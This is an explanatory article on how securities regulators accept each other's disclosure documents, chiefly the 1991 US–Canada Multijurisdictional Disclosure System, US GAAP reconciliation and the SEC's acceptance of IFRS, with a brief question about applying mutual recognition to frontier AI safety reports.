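# Accepting another country's disclosure documents: the US–Canada system, the SEC's acceptance of IFRS, and frontier AI model reports

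## What does it mean to accept a foreign disclosure document?

A disclosure document is a prospectus, annual report or similar document that the law requires a company to publish for investors. Each country writes its own rules for these documents, so a company that sells shares in two countries ordinarily has to satisfy both sets. Several times since 1991, securities regulators have agreed to accept a document written under another country's rules, or part of one, in place of what their own rules require. The company selling the securities, called the issuer, writes the document under the home regulator's rules and asks the host regulator to accept it.

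### What companies publish, and who checks it

A company selling shares knows far more about itself than buyers do, and if it needs money, it has reasons to leave out bad news. The US Securities Act of 1933 addresses this by requiring issuers to give investors the significant facts and by prohibiting fraud in the sale. It leaves investors to judge whether the shares are worth buying.

An issuer provides a prospectus when it offers securities for sale. In the United States, the prospectus must describe the issuer's business, financial condition, results, risks and management, and include audited financial statements, according to *What is a Registration Statement?*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The Maryland Attorney General's *How to Read a Prospectus* explains that people who later buy the shares from other investors can find much the same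 kind of information in the annual report.

The financial statements need their own rules because a company's bank balance doesn't show its profit. If a mining company spends $10 million drilling for ore, it might count the whole sum as a cost this year, or treat it as an asset and spread the cost over the life of the mine. An accounting standard determines which method it uses. US public companies use US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles). Much of the rest of the world uses IFRS (International Financial Reporting Standards), issued by a private body called the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). In an audit, an independent accountant tests the company's records and gives an opinion on whether the statements fairly follow the standard the company says it used, but not on whether the company is a good investment.

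A regulator's review is lighter than many people suppose. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), staff look at each reporting company at least once every three years and select share offerings to examine using criteria that the SEC does not disclose. They may review the whole filing, only the accounts, or only one issue. If something seems unclear or missing, they send the company a comment letter, and the company answers it or amends the document. Once the company has resolved every comment on an offering, it can ask the SEC to declare the registration effective so that the sale can go ahead. The SEC later publishes the letters. It does not assess the merits of the deal, and it states that its review does not guarantee that the disclosure is complete or accurate.

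Goggins (1990), in *Taking That First Step*, noted that the Ontario and Quebec commissions judged the merit of an offering as well as the adequacy of its disclosure, and that 34 American states had similar laws in 1985. A host country that relies on a foreign regulator's review may therefore be relying on a different test from its own, in this case a broader one.

### A Toronto mining company goes to New York

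Suppose a mining company in Toronto wants to pay for a new pit by selling shares in Toronto and New York at the same time. Canada regulates securities by province, so the company's home regulator is the Ontario Securities Commission. Its host regulator is the SEC.

The company's Toronto lawyers write a prospectus under the Ontario rules. If the SEC makes no allowance for that document, New York lawyers have to rework the same material to fit an American form and add whatever Ontario does not require. Accountants have to convert the accounts or explain how they differ from American ones. Reviewers in each country then send comments on their own timetable. *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets*, a practitioners' treatise by Greene, Beller and colleagues (2017), points to the fees in both countries and the delay, which can be a serious obstacle because good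 conditions for a particular offering may not last. For a mining company, a fall in the metal price during the extra weeks could prevent the sale.

Much of this work gives investors no new information. When Goggins compared the two countries' prospectuses, both had to cover the company's capital structure, business, acquisitions, directors' pay, use of the proceeds and material risks, and both had to include five years of audited accounts. Even where the rules conflicted, readers sometimes got the same facts. American auditors added a paragraph to their report when they had substantial doubts about a company's survival, while Canadian standards at the time forbade that paragraph if a note to the accounts already disclosed the problem. Goggins called this a difference of form, which is reasonable if investors read the notes.

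Foreign accounts were harder to accept. In a staff report on the internationalisation of markets, the SEC (1987) named differences in accounting principles, auditing standards and auditor independence as the main obstacles to public offerings by foreign companies. A company could convert its figures, though this took time and money. Auditing was a bigger problem, because a company whose auditors had not followed American procedures in past years might be unable to fix this later. Registration also required a company to keep reporting in the United States, and foreign companies worried about American lawsuits.

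A foreign company can avoid all of this by staying out of American markets, but the rules can still hurt the many Americans who have already bought its shares abroad. The same report described how such companies, when offering existing shareholders the right to buy new shares, escaped registration by leaving the Americans out or paying them cash instead. Either choice could cost the Americans money, so rules meant to protect them sometimes left them worse off than the company's other shareholders.

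US law already gives some relief to foreign private issuers. A non-US company, other than a government, qualifies as one if US residents hold no more than half of its voting securities, or if its management, assets and administration are mainly outside the US, according to Katten's *SEC Seeks Feedback on Foreign Private Issuer Definition and Accommodations*. For example, the SEC does not require quarterly reports from these companies, which instead furnish whatever interim reports their home law requires, according to Mondaq's *SEC Delivers On Promise Of Reforms*.

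The lighter duties rest on two assumptions: that someone in the company's home country supervises it, and that its shares trade mainly outside the United States. The second assumption has weakened. More than half of the foreign private issuers reporting in the United States now have shares that trade mostly or entirely there, according to SEC studies cited in The National Law Review's *SEC Seeks Comment Foreign Private Issuer Definition*. The SEC asked for comments on the definition in June 2025, and its 2026 agenda gave October 2026 as the expected date for a proposal, according to Mondaq's *Client Update*.

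### Four ways to treat the Toronto prospectus

The host regulator can insist on its own form of disclosure. A Toronto company selling securities in New York must then write a second prospectus to American specifications, because its Ontario prospectus does not meet the American requirement. Investors get documents in one format, and the issuer bears the cost. Well before 1985, the SEC had relaxed this approach with forms for foreign companies that made some allowance for what other countries commonly required.

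Regulators can also harmonise their rules by agreeing in advance on a common list of required disclosures. A company then writes one document, which each country accepts because it meets that country's own requirements. The SEC moved towards harmonisation in 1999, when it rebuilt its main form for foreign companies around standards from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' international body. Agreement is difficult because every country has to give up a requirement it values or take on one it doesn't.

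A host that recognises the home document skips that negotiation. The Ontario prospectus goes to New York investors with little or no change, under an American cover form with a few additions. This is called a wraparound filing. If Ontario does the same for American companies, the two jurisdictions have mutual recognition. Recognition requires more trust than a common template, because the host relies on rules it did not write and may also rely on another regulator to enforce them.

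The narrowest kind of recognition covers one part of the document, usually the accounts. The Toronto company would still write its prospectus to the American list but could include its IFRS accounts unchanged. Before allowing this, the host must decide that the foreign standard serves the host's own purpose well enough. A formal finding of this kind is called an equivalence decision, and the European Union has made one for US GAAP. The SEC has accepted IFRS accounts from foreign private issuers since a 2007 decision, though under its own procedure.

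Accepting a foreign document in any of these ways changes what the issuer has to write, and sometimes who reviews it before the sale. It doesn't have to change who is liable if the document is false. The SEC has kept the two matters separate since its plans of the 1980s, under which foreign and domestic issuers would face the same liability whichever country's form they used.

### The choice the SEC posed in 1985

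The SEC set out two of these treatments on 28 February 1985 in a concept release, a paper in which a regulator asks for comments before it proposes any rule. Under a "common prospectus", the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada would agree on what a single offering document had to contain. Under a "reciprocal prospectus", each would accept a document that the issuer's home country had accepted, if it met certain standards.

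In a letter to London a month earlier, the SEC's chairman expected the reciprocal plan to meet more opposition in the United States than the common prospectus, but thought it would be much easier to put into practice (Shad, 1985). Goggins explains the trade-off more fully. A common prospectus would make companies from different countries easier to compare and help build a uniform body of data for later trading, but it was impractical. A reciprocal prospectus would save issuers time and money, but it would make comparison harder. It would also remove the incentive to bring the rules together, since a company that can already use its home document has little reason to press for a common one.

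In *Internationalization of the Capital Markets*, SEC commissioner Cox (1986) told a conference of regulators in Paris that most of the seventy commentators who replied preferred the reciprocal approach, many with some supplement. Many thought the common prospectus might be the ideal but doubted that the three countries would agree on one soon. Most wanted a printed warning that the issuer had met its own country's requirements and that these were not necessarily comparable to American ones.

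Commentators agreed less about who would gain. Some expected foreign companies to benefit more than American ones, because American rules were stricter, and some worried about American companies that sold shares only at home. Others expected no such effect. At least one predicted that large international issuers would keep meeting most of the American standards voluntarily, so that investors would not discount their securities for limited disclosure. If that is right, a host country gives up less than it seems to by dropping a requirement, because investors would still expect the information. But this is a forecast, and it fits large companies that raise money often better than a small miner raising money once.

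Commentators disagreed more sharply over accounting. Some thought that compliance with the international accounting standards of the time was a sufficient safeguard. Others insisted on US GAAP because they feared that investors would otherwise be unable to compare companies, and that issuers could use devices such as hidden reserves, which let a company put profit aside in good years and release it in bad ones. Many of those who insisted on US GAAP wanted to keep the SEC's existing compromise, the reconciliation.

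### What a reconciliation does

A reconciliation is a schedule that starts from profit under one accounting standard, lists each material difference with its amount, and arrives at profit under another. It does the same for equity, the value of the shareholders' stake. The company keeps its home accounts and adds a bridge to the host's. For the Toronto company it might look like this, with every figure invented and tax ignored:

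| Invented example | $ million |
|---|---|
| Profit under IFRS | 100 |
| Exploration spending that the company treated as an asset under IFRS and must count as a cost under US GAAP | −12 |
| Recovery in the value of a mine that the company had earlier written down, which IFRS adds to profit and US GAAP does not allow | −8 |
| This year's depreciation of exploration spending from earlier years, which US GAAP had already counted in full as a cost | +5 |
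| Profit under US GAAP | 85 |

An investor can now compare this company's figure directly with that of a miner in Nevada, and can see that the gap of 15 comes from accounting rules rather than either company's mining performance. The third adjustment also shows why the exercise is expensive. It is needed only because the two standards treated drilling differently in earlier years, so the company has to keep a second record of that spending for as long as the mine operates.

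How useful a reconciliation is depends on what the investor is buying. The SEC's staff argued in 1987 that investment-grade bonds trade largely on their yield and credit rating, so a foreign company selling only those bonds could do without one. Share buyers rely much more on the profit figure.

The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS), which the United States and Canada brought into force in 1991, combined the two 1985 approaches and kept the reconciliation requirement for certain offerings. Greene and colleagues describe that requirement as historically the heaviest burden on Canadian companies using the system. Most of these companies no longer have to reconcile, because Canadian public companies moved to IFRS from 2011 and the SEC no longer requires a reconciliation from foreign private issuers that use IFRS as issued by the IASB.

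Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, now face a similar problem. They may have to produce overlapping safety reports on the same model for California, New York and the European Union. Could one of these jurisdictions accept a report written for another, and if so, which of the four treatments would suit that report?

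## How does the US–Canada disclosure system work?

Under the MJDS, a Canadian company can sell securities in the United States with the prospectus it wrote for its Canadian regulator, and an American company can do the same in Canada. A Canadian company using the system must still meet some US requirements, because the SEC kept some of its own in 1991 and added more after a 2002 statute. The SEC therefore overstated slightly when it wrote in its adopting release in the Federal Register (1991) that only one country would regulate an offering made in both.

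### Negotiating the system, 1989–1991

The SEC followed its 1985 concept release with draft rules for Canadian companies on 24 July 1989, and the Ontario and Quebec commissions published drafts for American ones. The SEC received thirty-five letters, most of them supportive, with suggested refinements. In October 1990 it published a broader draft that covered mergers and let more companies make rights offerings, in which existing shareholders can buy new shares. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the group through which the provincial regulators work together, followed with a largely parallel draft. Both sets of rules took effect on 1 July 1991.

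The 1985 plan had also included the United Kingdom, but the 1989 proposal covered only Canada. The SEC justified the choice mainly with numbers. Of the 463 foreign companies that filed regular reports with it, more than 240 were Canadian, and Britain came next with 49. Canadian companies had also made 54 public offerings in the United States in 1989 and 1990, worth about $11.9 billion. In *Opening Statement*, SEC chairman Breeden (1991) added that Canada had developed markets, a strong regulatory tradition and highly developed accounting and auditing standards. He said the two countries' requirements differed in detail, but both aimed to give investors enough information to make an informed decision.

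Some of this similarity was new. Greene and colleagues list several rules that Canadian regulators adopted during the talks. In 1989 Ontario began to require a "management's discussion and analysis", the part of an annual report in which managers explain the company's results. In 1991 the Canadian regulators allowed shelf offerings, in which a company clears a basic prospectus once and later sells securities under it in batches, adding a short supplement each time. They modelled these rules on the SEC's.

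Covering mergers also required a change in Canadian rules. Canadian law generally did not require a prospectus for securities that a company issued in a merger, because shareholders received a circular before they voted. When the SEC published its 1990 draft, Ontario required only that the circular describe the deal in enough detail for shareholders to make a reasoned judgment. Canadian regulators then raised the standard to that of a prospectus, which the SEC gave as its reason for accepting the circulars.

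The SEC changed its position too, though by less. Its 1990 draft counted only the top three credit rating categories as investment grade, but the SEC promised to add the fourth if Canadian regulators did. Canadian regulators added it, and the SEC then did the same.

Canada may have wanted some of these rules anyway. Even so, the MJDS relied on more harmonisation than its name suggests. The two countries never wrote a common prospectus, but Canada closed several gaps before the SEC agreed to accept its documents. A host regulator probably has the most influence over the home country's rules before it agrees, because it can still refuse.

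### Which companies and deals qualify

The SEC wrote different forms for different kinds of deal, and each serves as the American cover for a wraparound filing. Every form requires the company to be incorporated in Canada and, except for some government-owned companies, to be a foreign private issuer. *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System and Other Cross-Border Offerings* (Bloomenthal and Wolff, 1992) sets out the original tests for the main forms, and the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) gives later ones.

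| Form | Used for | Main tests in 1991 | Main tests later |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-7 | Rights offerings | 36 months of reporting and 12 months of stock-exchange listing in Canada; no size test | Unchanged |
| F-8 | Mergers and exchange offers, if US holders have less than 25% of the shares | As for F-7, plus a public float of C$75 million | Public float of $75 million |
| F-80 | The same deals, if US holders have less than 40% | As for F-8 | As for F-8 |
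| F-9 | Investment-grade debt and preferred shares | 36 months of reporting; a size test only for convertible securities | 12 months of reporting; withdrawn at the end of 2012 |
| F-10 | Almost any security | 36 months of reporting, shares worth C$360 million in total and a public float of C$75 million | 12 months of reporting and a public float of US$75 million |
| 40-F | Annual reports | Mainly for companies that qualify for F-10 or F-9 | Mainly for companies that qualify for F-10 |

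In an exchange offer, a bidder pays for another company's shares with its own securities. The public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. For this purpose, the 1991 rules treated anyone with more than 10 per cent of the company as an insider. The SEC manual states the float for Forms F-8 and F-80 in Canadian dollars, but Greene and colleagues give it in American dollars.

The tests are loosest where Americans already own the company's shares. The SEC wanted companies to stop leaving American shareholders out of rights offerings, so it set no size test for Form F-7. But a company that offers its own securities to buy another company must meet a float test, because the target's shareholders never chose to invest in the bidder.

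The SEC wanted large issuers for Form F-10, which a company can use to find entirely new investors. It reasoned that many people follow a large company, so its market price can be expected to reflect what is publicly known about it. According to Breeden, the SEC derived the threshold from an existing form for foreign companies, which required a market value of $300 million and three years of reports to the SEC. The MJDS version instead counted three years of reports to a Canadian regulator.

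The SEC later dropped the market-value test and cut the required reporting history to twelve months. The manual listed the lower figures by September 2008. Suppose the Toronto mining company's shares are worth C$250 million and its founder holds C$100 million of them, leaving a float of C$150 million. In 1991 the company would have passed the float test but failed the market-value test, whereas today it qualifies. Fewer people follow a company of that size, which weakens the SEC's original reasoning. Greene and colleagues note that many eligible Canadian companies have no substantial market following in the United States. American investors in these companies have to rely more on Canadian rules and reviewers.

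Form F-80 exists because American states also regulate securities sales. The SEC was willing to accept Canadian documents for mergers and exchange offers if Americans held less than 40 per cent of the shares, but state regulators would accept a limit of no more than 25 per cent. The SEC therefore created F-80, a second and otherwise identical form, for deals between the two limits, so that states could identify and review them.

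The system also has limits that do not depend on a company's size. A Canadian company that buys an American one with its own shares must use the SEC's ordinary forms, even if it has sold securities in the United States for years. If Canadian law exempts an offering from the prospectus requirement and the company therefore writes no prospectus, it cannot use the MJDS, because there is no Canadian document for the SEC to accept.

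The SEC applied the same idea to takeover bids. A bidder for a Canadian company can follow Canadian takeover rules in the United States if Americans hold less than 40 per cent of the shares. But if Canadian regulators excuse the bidder from a rule that gives shareholders a protection American law also requires, the bidder cannot use the MJDS unless the SEC agrees. The SEC was therefore relying on the Canadian protections that applied to each bid, rather than on any decision a Canadian regulator made.

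### One offering, from Toronto to New York

Suppose the mining company now wants to sell new shares in both countries at once. It has reported to the Ontario Securities Commission for five years and is up to date with its filings. Because its shares trade on the Toronto Stock Exchange, it can probably use Canada's short-form prospectus, which describes the offering and refers readers to the company's existing annual report and accounts for most other information. Greene and colleagues note that without the MJDS, a company that had never sold securities in the United States would generally have to write a long-form American prospectus.

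The company's lawyers then prepare Form F-10. They attach the Canadian prospectus to a cover page and add four printed warnings for American readers:

- the company prepared the document under foreign disclosure rules;
- the investment may have tax consequences in both countries;
- investors may find it hard to enforce American legal claims against a company based abroad;
- the SEC has not approved the securities.

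The lawyers also disclose any arrangement for the company to cover its directors' legal liabilities, because Canadian law did not require that information. They attach as exhibits the documents the prospectus refers to and the written consent of the auditors and any other named experts. The company uses a separate form to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers on its behalf. The lawyers may cut passages that matter only to Canadian buyers, such as the names of underwriters selling only in Canada.

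Greene and colleagues report that companies increasingly add items to the wraparound that the rules don't require but American investors expect, such as summary financial information, much as one commentator predicted in 1985.

On Monday, say, the company files a preliminary prospectus in Ontario and the same document, marked as preliminary, with the SEC. It can now offer the shares to Americans but not yet sell them. The Ontario staff review the prospectus, and the regulators allow themselves three business days for a short-form document. The SEC's staff ordinarily do not review it, but they reserve the right to step in if they have reason to believe something is wrong with the filing or the offering. The SEC can still halt the sale.

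If the Ontario staff have no difficult comments, they clear the final prospectus by Thursday or Friday. The company files it with the SEC on Form F-10, the registration takes effect immediately, and sales can begin in both countries. MLT Aikins' *Leveraging the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* gives the minimum as three to four business days.

When an offering takes place in both countries at once, no one has to notify the SEC separately that Ontario has cleared it. Under the 1990 draft, the registration would have taken effect only when the company or a Canadian regulator told the SEC that the securities could legally be sold in Canada. The SEC dropped this step for these offerings.

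The SEC applies a waiting period to Canadian companies that sell only in the United States. Such a company must still file its prospectus with a province that agrees to review it. The company then names a date at least seven days after the SEC filing, and the registration takes effect on that date unless the province selects the document for review, which can cause a delay. If the province clears the prospectus sooner and the SEC receives written notice, the company doesn't have to wait the full seven days. According to the Federal Register release, the waiting period gives Canadian staff time to raise concerns and reduces companies' incentive to skip registration in Canada.

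Greene and colleagues consider the near-elimination of SEC review one of the most important parts of the system. An SEC review generally takes much longer than a Canadian one. Before 1991, a company selling securities in both countries had to delay the Canadian sale until the SEC had finished, or find another way to align the two timetables.

After the sale, the company must keep reporting to the SEC. It files its Canadian annual report and audited accounts under Form 40-F on the same day it files them in Canada, and sends other important announcements under Form 6-K. Under Canadian rules, the annual report ordinarily covers two years of accounts, while most other foreign companies must give the SEC three.

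### What the United States did not waive

The SEC's largest exception in 1991 was the reconciliation to US GAAP. A company selling shares on Form F-10 had to include one, as did most companies filing annual reports on Form 40-F. For a share offering, the reconciliation had to include all the disclosures required by US GAAP and the SEC's accounting rules, including results for each line of business and extra data on oil and gas. In an annual report, the company had to reconcile only its profit and the main items on its balance sheet.

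Forms F-7, F-8, F-80 and F-9 required no reconciliation. Breeden's reason for not requiring it for investment-grade debt was similar to the one the SEC's staff had given in 1987, that buyers of such debt depend less on earnings than share buyers do. He doubted whether Canadian profit figures were comparable with American ones, but he did not doubt the quality of Canadian accounting.

Breeden also proposed that the requirement expire after two years, once the SEC better understood its costs and benefits. The 1991 rules therefore set it to expire on 1 July 1993 unless the SEC took further action, but the SEC kept it.

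In 1996 a member of the SEC's accounting staff said publicly that colleagues had informally checked a selection of MJDS filings. They found that some reconciliations did not meet the requirements or contained significant inaccuracies, and that some filings broke other technical rules. The staff member warned that the SEC might start reviewing MJDS documents. Greene and colleagues suggest that the warning may have been the SEC's attempt to get companies to comply without giving up its no-review policy, which it did continue.

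The episode shows a weakness in this division of work. The US required the reconciliation, but Canadian staff reviewed the document that contained it. They had no obvious reason to be experts in US GAAP, and the SEC's staff were not reviewing it. The check was informal and covered only selected filings, so it cannot show how common the errors were. But a host regulator that adds its own requirements to a foreign document probably has to check those parts itself.

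The SEC was more accommodating about audits. It accepted audits done under Canadian standards. Auditors had to meet American independence rules starting with the most recent financial year in the company's first MJDS filing, but Canadian independence rules were enough for earlier years. This eased the problem of past audits that the SEC's staff had raised in 1987. The SEC waived its independence rules for rights offerings.

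Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies. Under the rules that the SEC wrote to carry it out, MJDS companies must make disclosures that Canadian law may not require. According to the SEC manual, the main additions to Form 40-F are:

- signed certifications of the annual report by the chief executive and chief financial officer;
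- a report on internal control, meaning the procedures that keep a company's accounts reliable, and for larger companies an auditor's opinion on those procedures;
- an evaluation of the company's wider procedures for collecting the information it has to disclose;
- statements about the financial expertise on the board's audit committee, the code of ethics for senior officers, and what the company pays its auditors;
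- information on commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, and a table of contractual obligations.

Auditors of MJDS companies must also follow the independence rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator that the Act created. Newer Canadian issuers that qualify as "emerging growth companies" under American law can put off the auditor's opinion on internal control.

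The Act also reduced the SEC's reliance on Canadian regulators' review. It requires SEC staff to review MJDS companies' filings as they do any other company's. An offering on Form F-10 can still go ahead without an SEC review, but the SEC may now review the annual reports that the offering relies on.

None of this required Canada's agreement. Although the SEC had accepted Canadian rules in place of its own disclosure forms, Canadian companies still had to follow a later statute that applied to nearly everyone. A company that qualifies for recognition today can't be sure how much of the host country's law it will have to follow in ten years. American law on fraud and misstatement applied to MJDS documents from the beginning.

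### How the reconciliation and Form F-9 disappeared

Most Canadian companies no longer have to reconcile their accounts because Canada changed its accounting standard. The SEC's 2007 decision on IFRS did not apply to companies that still used Canadian GAAP. Canadian regulators then required public companies to use IFRS for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2011, with an extra year for some companies in industries with government-regulated prices. Once a company switched, the 2007 decision applied and it could stop reconciling its accounts.

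The reconciliation requirement was due to lapse in 1993 but lasted about eighteen more years. It ended without the SEC ever finding that Canadian GAAP was close enough to US GAAP. Form F-10 still requires a reconciliation for accounts that do not follow IFRS, but Greene and colleagues call this moot now that Canadian companies have switched to IFRS. They say the cost of reconciliation kept some issuers from using the MJDS at all.

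Some companies incorporated in Canada have too many American ties to count as foreign private issuers, and could not use the MJDS. The SEC used to let them file Canadian GAAP accounts with a reconciliation, but since the 2011 financial year they have had the heavier duty of preparing their accounts under US GAAP.

The move to IFRS also removed the main reason for Form F-9, which let companies sell investment-grade debt without reconciling. Once companies using Form F-10 no longer had to reconcile either, the SEC considered F-9 unnecessary. It was already reviewing its forms because the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required it to remove references to credit ratings, and eligibility for F-9 depended on a rating. The SEC withdrew the form on 31 December 2012.

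But the two forms had different eligibility tests, and some borrowers qualified only for Form F-9. A subsidiary with a good credit rating might have no publicly traded shares, and so no float, and no guarantee from its parent. Companies owned by Canadian governments also had no float, because they had no outside shareholders. The SEC let companies that would have qualified for Form F-9 at the end of 2012 use Form F-10 for the same kind of offering until the end of 2015. After that, they had to meet the float test, get a guarantee from a parent that met it, or go without the MJDS.

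### American companies in Canada

The system also covers American companies selling securities in Canada. IAS Plus' *71-101, The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, a page on an accounting reference site, calls this route "northbound" and the Canadian companies' route "southbound". An eligible American company can use a prospectus written under SEC rules to sell securities to the public in every Canadian province and territory, without a Canadian review. It also follows the SEC's shelf rules and can use its American reports to meet its continuing duties in Canada. In 1991, about 40 American companies, including IBM, General Motors and Citicorp, had shares listed on Canadian exchanges.

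Canada had to adopt the system province by province. The CSA published a common policy statement, National Policy 45, and each province and territory issued its own orders to implement it. The Ontario Securities Commission (1997) said the Canadian rules were meant to remove unnecessary obstacles to American companies' offerings. A formal rule, National Instrument 71-101, replaced the policy statement in 1998 (British Columbia Securities Commission, *71-101CP*, 1998).

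Canada's eligibility tests are largely the same as the American ones, but Canada kept some of its own rules. If Canadians own 20 per cent or more of an American company, a takeover bid for it must follow certain Canadian rules as well as American ones. One of these Canadian rules concerns what the bidder paid for shares before the bid. Additional Canadian rules may apply to some mergers that involve American companies.

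The strongest Canadian worry in 1991 was that Canada's securities dealers could lose underwriting work to American rivals if Canadian companies began raising more of their money in the United States. Banks owned several of these dealers, and an American law of the time, the Glass-Steagall Act, limited how much underwriting a bank-owned dealer could do in the United States. The CSA therefore insisted on what it called a safety valve. Canadian regulators would monitor the effect on dealers and, if appropriate, hold hearings within about two years. If the hearings showed lasting material harm, both the CSA and the SEC would start the process of changing the rules.

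Canadian investors also gave up a protection, because an American prospectus that Canadian regulators had not reviewed reached buyers in Toronto without the merit test that Goggins had described in Ontario and Quebec.

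## How much has the US–Canada system been used, and why has it stayed bilateral?

Canadian companies began using the MJDS as soon as it opened, though at about the same rate as they had already been selling securities in the United States. Between July 1991 and December 1993, 50 Canadian companies filed 70 registration statements under the system, covering more than $11 billion of securities, according to an SEC staff summary cited in *Recent Developments in International Securities Regulation* (Wolff, 1995).

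That comes to 28 filings and about $4.5 billion a year. In 1989 and 1990, before the system existed, Canadian companies made 27 public offerings a year in the United States, worth about $6 billion a year. These figures show no sign of a surge after the system began, but the comparison is rough because the later count leaves out Canadian companies that still used the SEC's ordinary forms and includes securities that companies registered but may not have sold.

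The SEC loosened the system's size tests in November 1993, too late to affect that count much. In April 1994 it let foreign companies put debt, shares and other securities on one shelf registration without fixing the amount of each. Ninety-seven companies had already used this arrangement under the SEC's domestic rules by the end of 1993. According to Wolff, the SEC did not extend it to companies filing under the MJDS. A large Canadian company that wanted to choose between selling bonds and shares at short notice might therefore have preferred the ordinary forms, even with an SEC review.

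### The record since 2003

SEC staff made a fuller count for the agency's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025), which requested comments on which companies should get the lighter duties of a foreign private issuer. For the 2023 financial year, 146 companies filed annual reports under the MJDS on Form 40-F, and 967 other foreign companies used the ordinary annual report, Form 20-F. About one in eight therefore reported through the MJDS.

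The percentages in the SEC's tables imply that the 967 include about 74 companies incorporated in Canada that filed Form 20-F. Roughly two-thirds of the Canadian companies filing either Form 20-F or Form 40-F therefore used the MJDS. The others may have been too small or too new to qualify.

The number of MJDS companies rose and fell over those twenty years without a trend. The number filing Form 20-F changed much more, falling from 950 in 2004 to 656 in 2016 and then climbing to its 2023 level. The factors that drove foreign companies out of American markets and then back in seem to have had little effect on the Canadian companies using MJDS.

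Fewer companies use the system to register new securities. About 52 a year file Form F-10, which can be used for almost any offering, according to PRIA's *SEC Eyes Extension for Canadian Stock Registration Form* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 SEC paperwork notice. That is about a third as many as file annual reports under the system. The figure understates the number of sales, because one shelf registration can cover several. But in any one year, most companies in the MJDS are probably using it to keep up their American reporting.

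The SEC estimates that each Form F-10 takes about 30 hours of work, three-quarters of it done by outside professionals at $600 an hour. That comes to about $13,600 per filing, a trivial cost compared with a $100 million offering. The estimate presumably covers only the American additions, since the company has to write its Canadian prospectus anyway.

The takeover part of the system is rarely used. When someone bids for a Canadian company under the MJDS, the target can give American shareholders its recommendation on Schedule 14D-9F, relying on the disclosure that Canadian law requires. The SEC expects about one such filing a year, according to PRIA's *SEC Extends Canadian Stock Offer Disclosure Forms* (2025). The estimate may be just a placeholder, but it can't be much too low if the SEC still thinks the form is worth renewing.

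None of these figures include American companies using the system in Canada, because those companies file their ordinary documents with the SEC. The pool of likely users was small, with about 40 American companies listed on Canadian exchanges in 1991. Wolff also mentions a Canadian ruling of 1993–94 that made it easier to sell securities privately in Canada as part of an international offering. After that, an American company that wanted only a few large Canadian investors could sell to them without using the system or issuing a public prospectus there.

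Good evidence is hard to find on whether the MJDS cut costs or led companies to make cross-border offerings they would otherwise have skipped. A convincing study might compare Canadian companies just large enough to qualify with similar companies just below the threshold. Counting offerings before and after 1991 is much weaker, because interest rates, share prices and companies' demand for capital also changed.

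Users said that they benefited from the system. In *Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS)* (1999), a letter to the SEC's chairman, the Canadian Bar Association's business lawyers wrote that it gave Canadian companies quick and cost-effective access to American markets, and gave American investors offerings that they might not otherwise have seen. These lawyers often represented the companies and underwriters that used the system. Their claim about speed is easy to believe, because the SEC's review used to delay a Canadian sale. But they gave no figures, so the letter doesn't show how much money the speed was worth.

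### No second Canada

The SEC originally expected to bring in other countries, and it called Canada the "logical first partner" when it adopted the system. More than half of the foreign companies reporting to the SEC were Canadian, so one agreement covered most of them.

No other country with comparable rules has offered nearly as much in return. The table shows how many companies filed Form 20-F for the 2023 financial year, by headquarters location, calculated from the counts and percentages in the SEC's 2025 tables. The last column shows how many of these companies had less than 10 per cent of their share trading outside the United States.

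| Headquarters | Companies filing Form 20-F | Less than 10% of trading outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| China | 216 | 199 |
| Israel | 102 | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 33 |
| Singapore | 44 | 42 |
| Hong Kong | 43 | 40 |
| Australia | 21 | 11 |

An agreement with Britain would cover at most 59 of these companies, not many more than the 49 British companies that reported to the SEC around 1990. An agreement with Australia would cover 21. For each agreement, the SEC would have to study a whole body of foreign law and then monitor it for changes.

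China has by far the most companies, but recognition would work poorly for them. Many companies are run from one country and incorporated in another. The tables imply that 318 of the Form 20-F filers were incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which the SEC describes as having limited reporting requirements. If such a company's shares trade only in New York, it may have no full home-country report for the SEC to accept. The SEC noted that some jurisdictions rely on the American rules for foreign companies as the main regulation of their own issuers.

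The MJDS may have stayed bilateral partly because Canada was an unusual case, a neighbour with similar law and hundreds of companies that published full reports at home. The number of companies isn't the full explanation, though, because the 1985 plan included a British agreement, and several dozen large companies might have justified the effort. The SEC also found another way to help those companies.

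### The SEC turns to common standards, 1998–1999

In the late 1990s the SEC began to prefer rules that it could apply to companies from every country, and the MJDS came to look like an exception. The SEC rebuilt its main form for foreign companies around the IOSCO disclosure standards in September 1999, and the following month it adopted rules for cross-border takeovers and rights offerings by foreign companies in general. A common standard takes years to negotiate, but the SEC has to examine it only once, and companies from any country can then use it.

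The MJDS had already come under pressure from a proposal about American companies. SEC (1998) proposed rewriting the whole system for registering securities, in a package so large and complicated that people called it the "Aircraft Carrier". Large companies with a wide market following could have filed a new Form B and then sold securities whenever they chose, without a prior staff review. This would have given American companies much of the speed that Canadian companies had under the MJDS.

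The SEC wanted to apply Form B's size tests to most MJDS forms as well. A Canadian company would have needed a public float of at least US$250 million, or a float of at least US$75 million and average daily trading of at least $1 million in its shares. A mining company with a float of US$100 million qualified under the existing test, but would have lost access to the MJDS if its shares traded at only $400,000 a day. The SEC admitted that some companies might be shut out and asked whether the new thresholds would leave too few able to use the system.

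Canadian companies would also have found it harder to move from the MJDS to Form B, because MJDS filings would not have counted towards the reporting and registration history that Form B required. The SEC explained that a company could otherwise enter American markets and keep selling there without SEC staff ever reading its disclosure documents. This was a serious objection to the 1991 arrangement, because although Canadian staff might review every offering well, the SEC would have no experience of its own by which to judge the company. Congress later dealt with part of the problem in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required SEC staff to review the reports of MJDS companies.

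The SEC asked whether Form B made some or all of the Canadian forms unnecessary, but it did not propose to abolish the MJDS. Even so, a year later Canadian lawyers believed that abolition was a real possibility, and the Canadian Bar Association wrote to oppose it.

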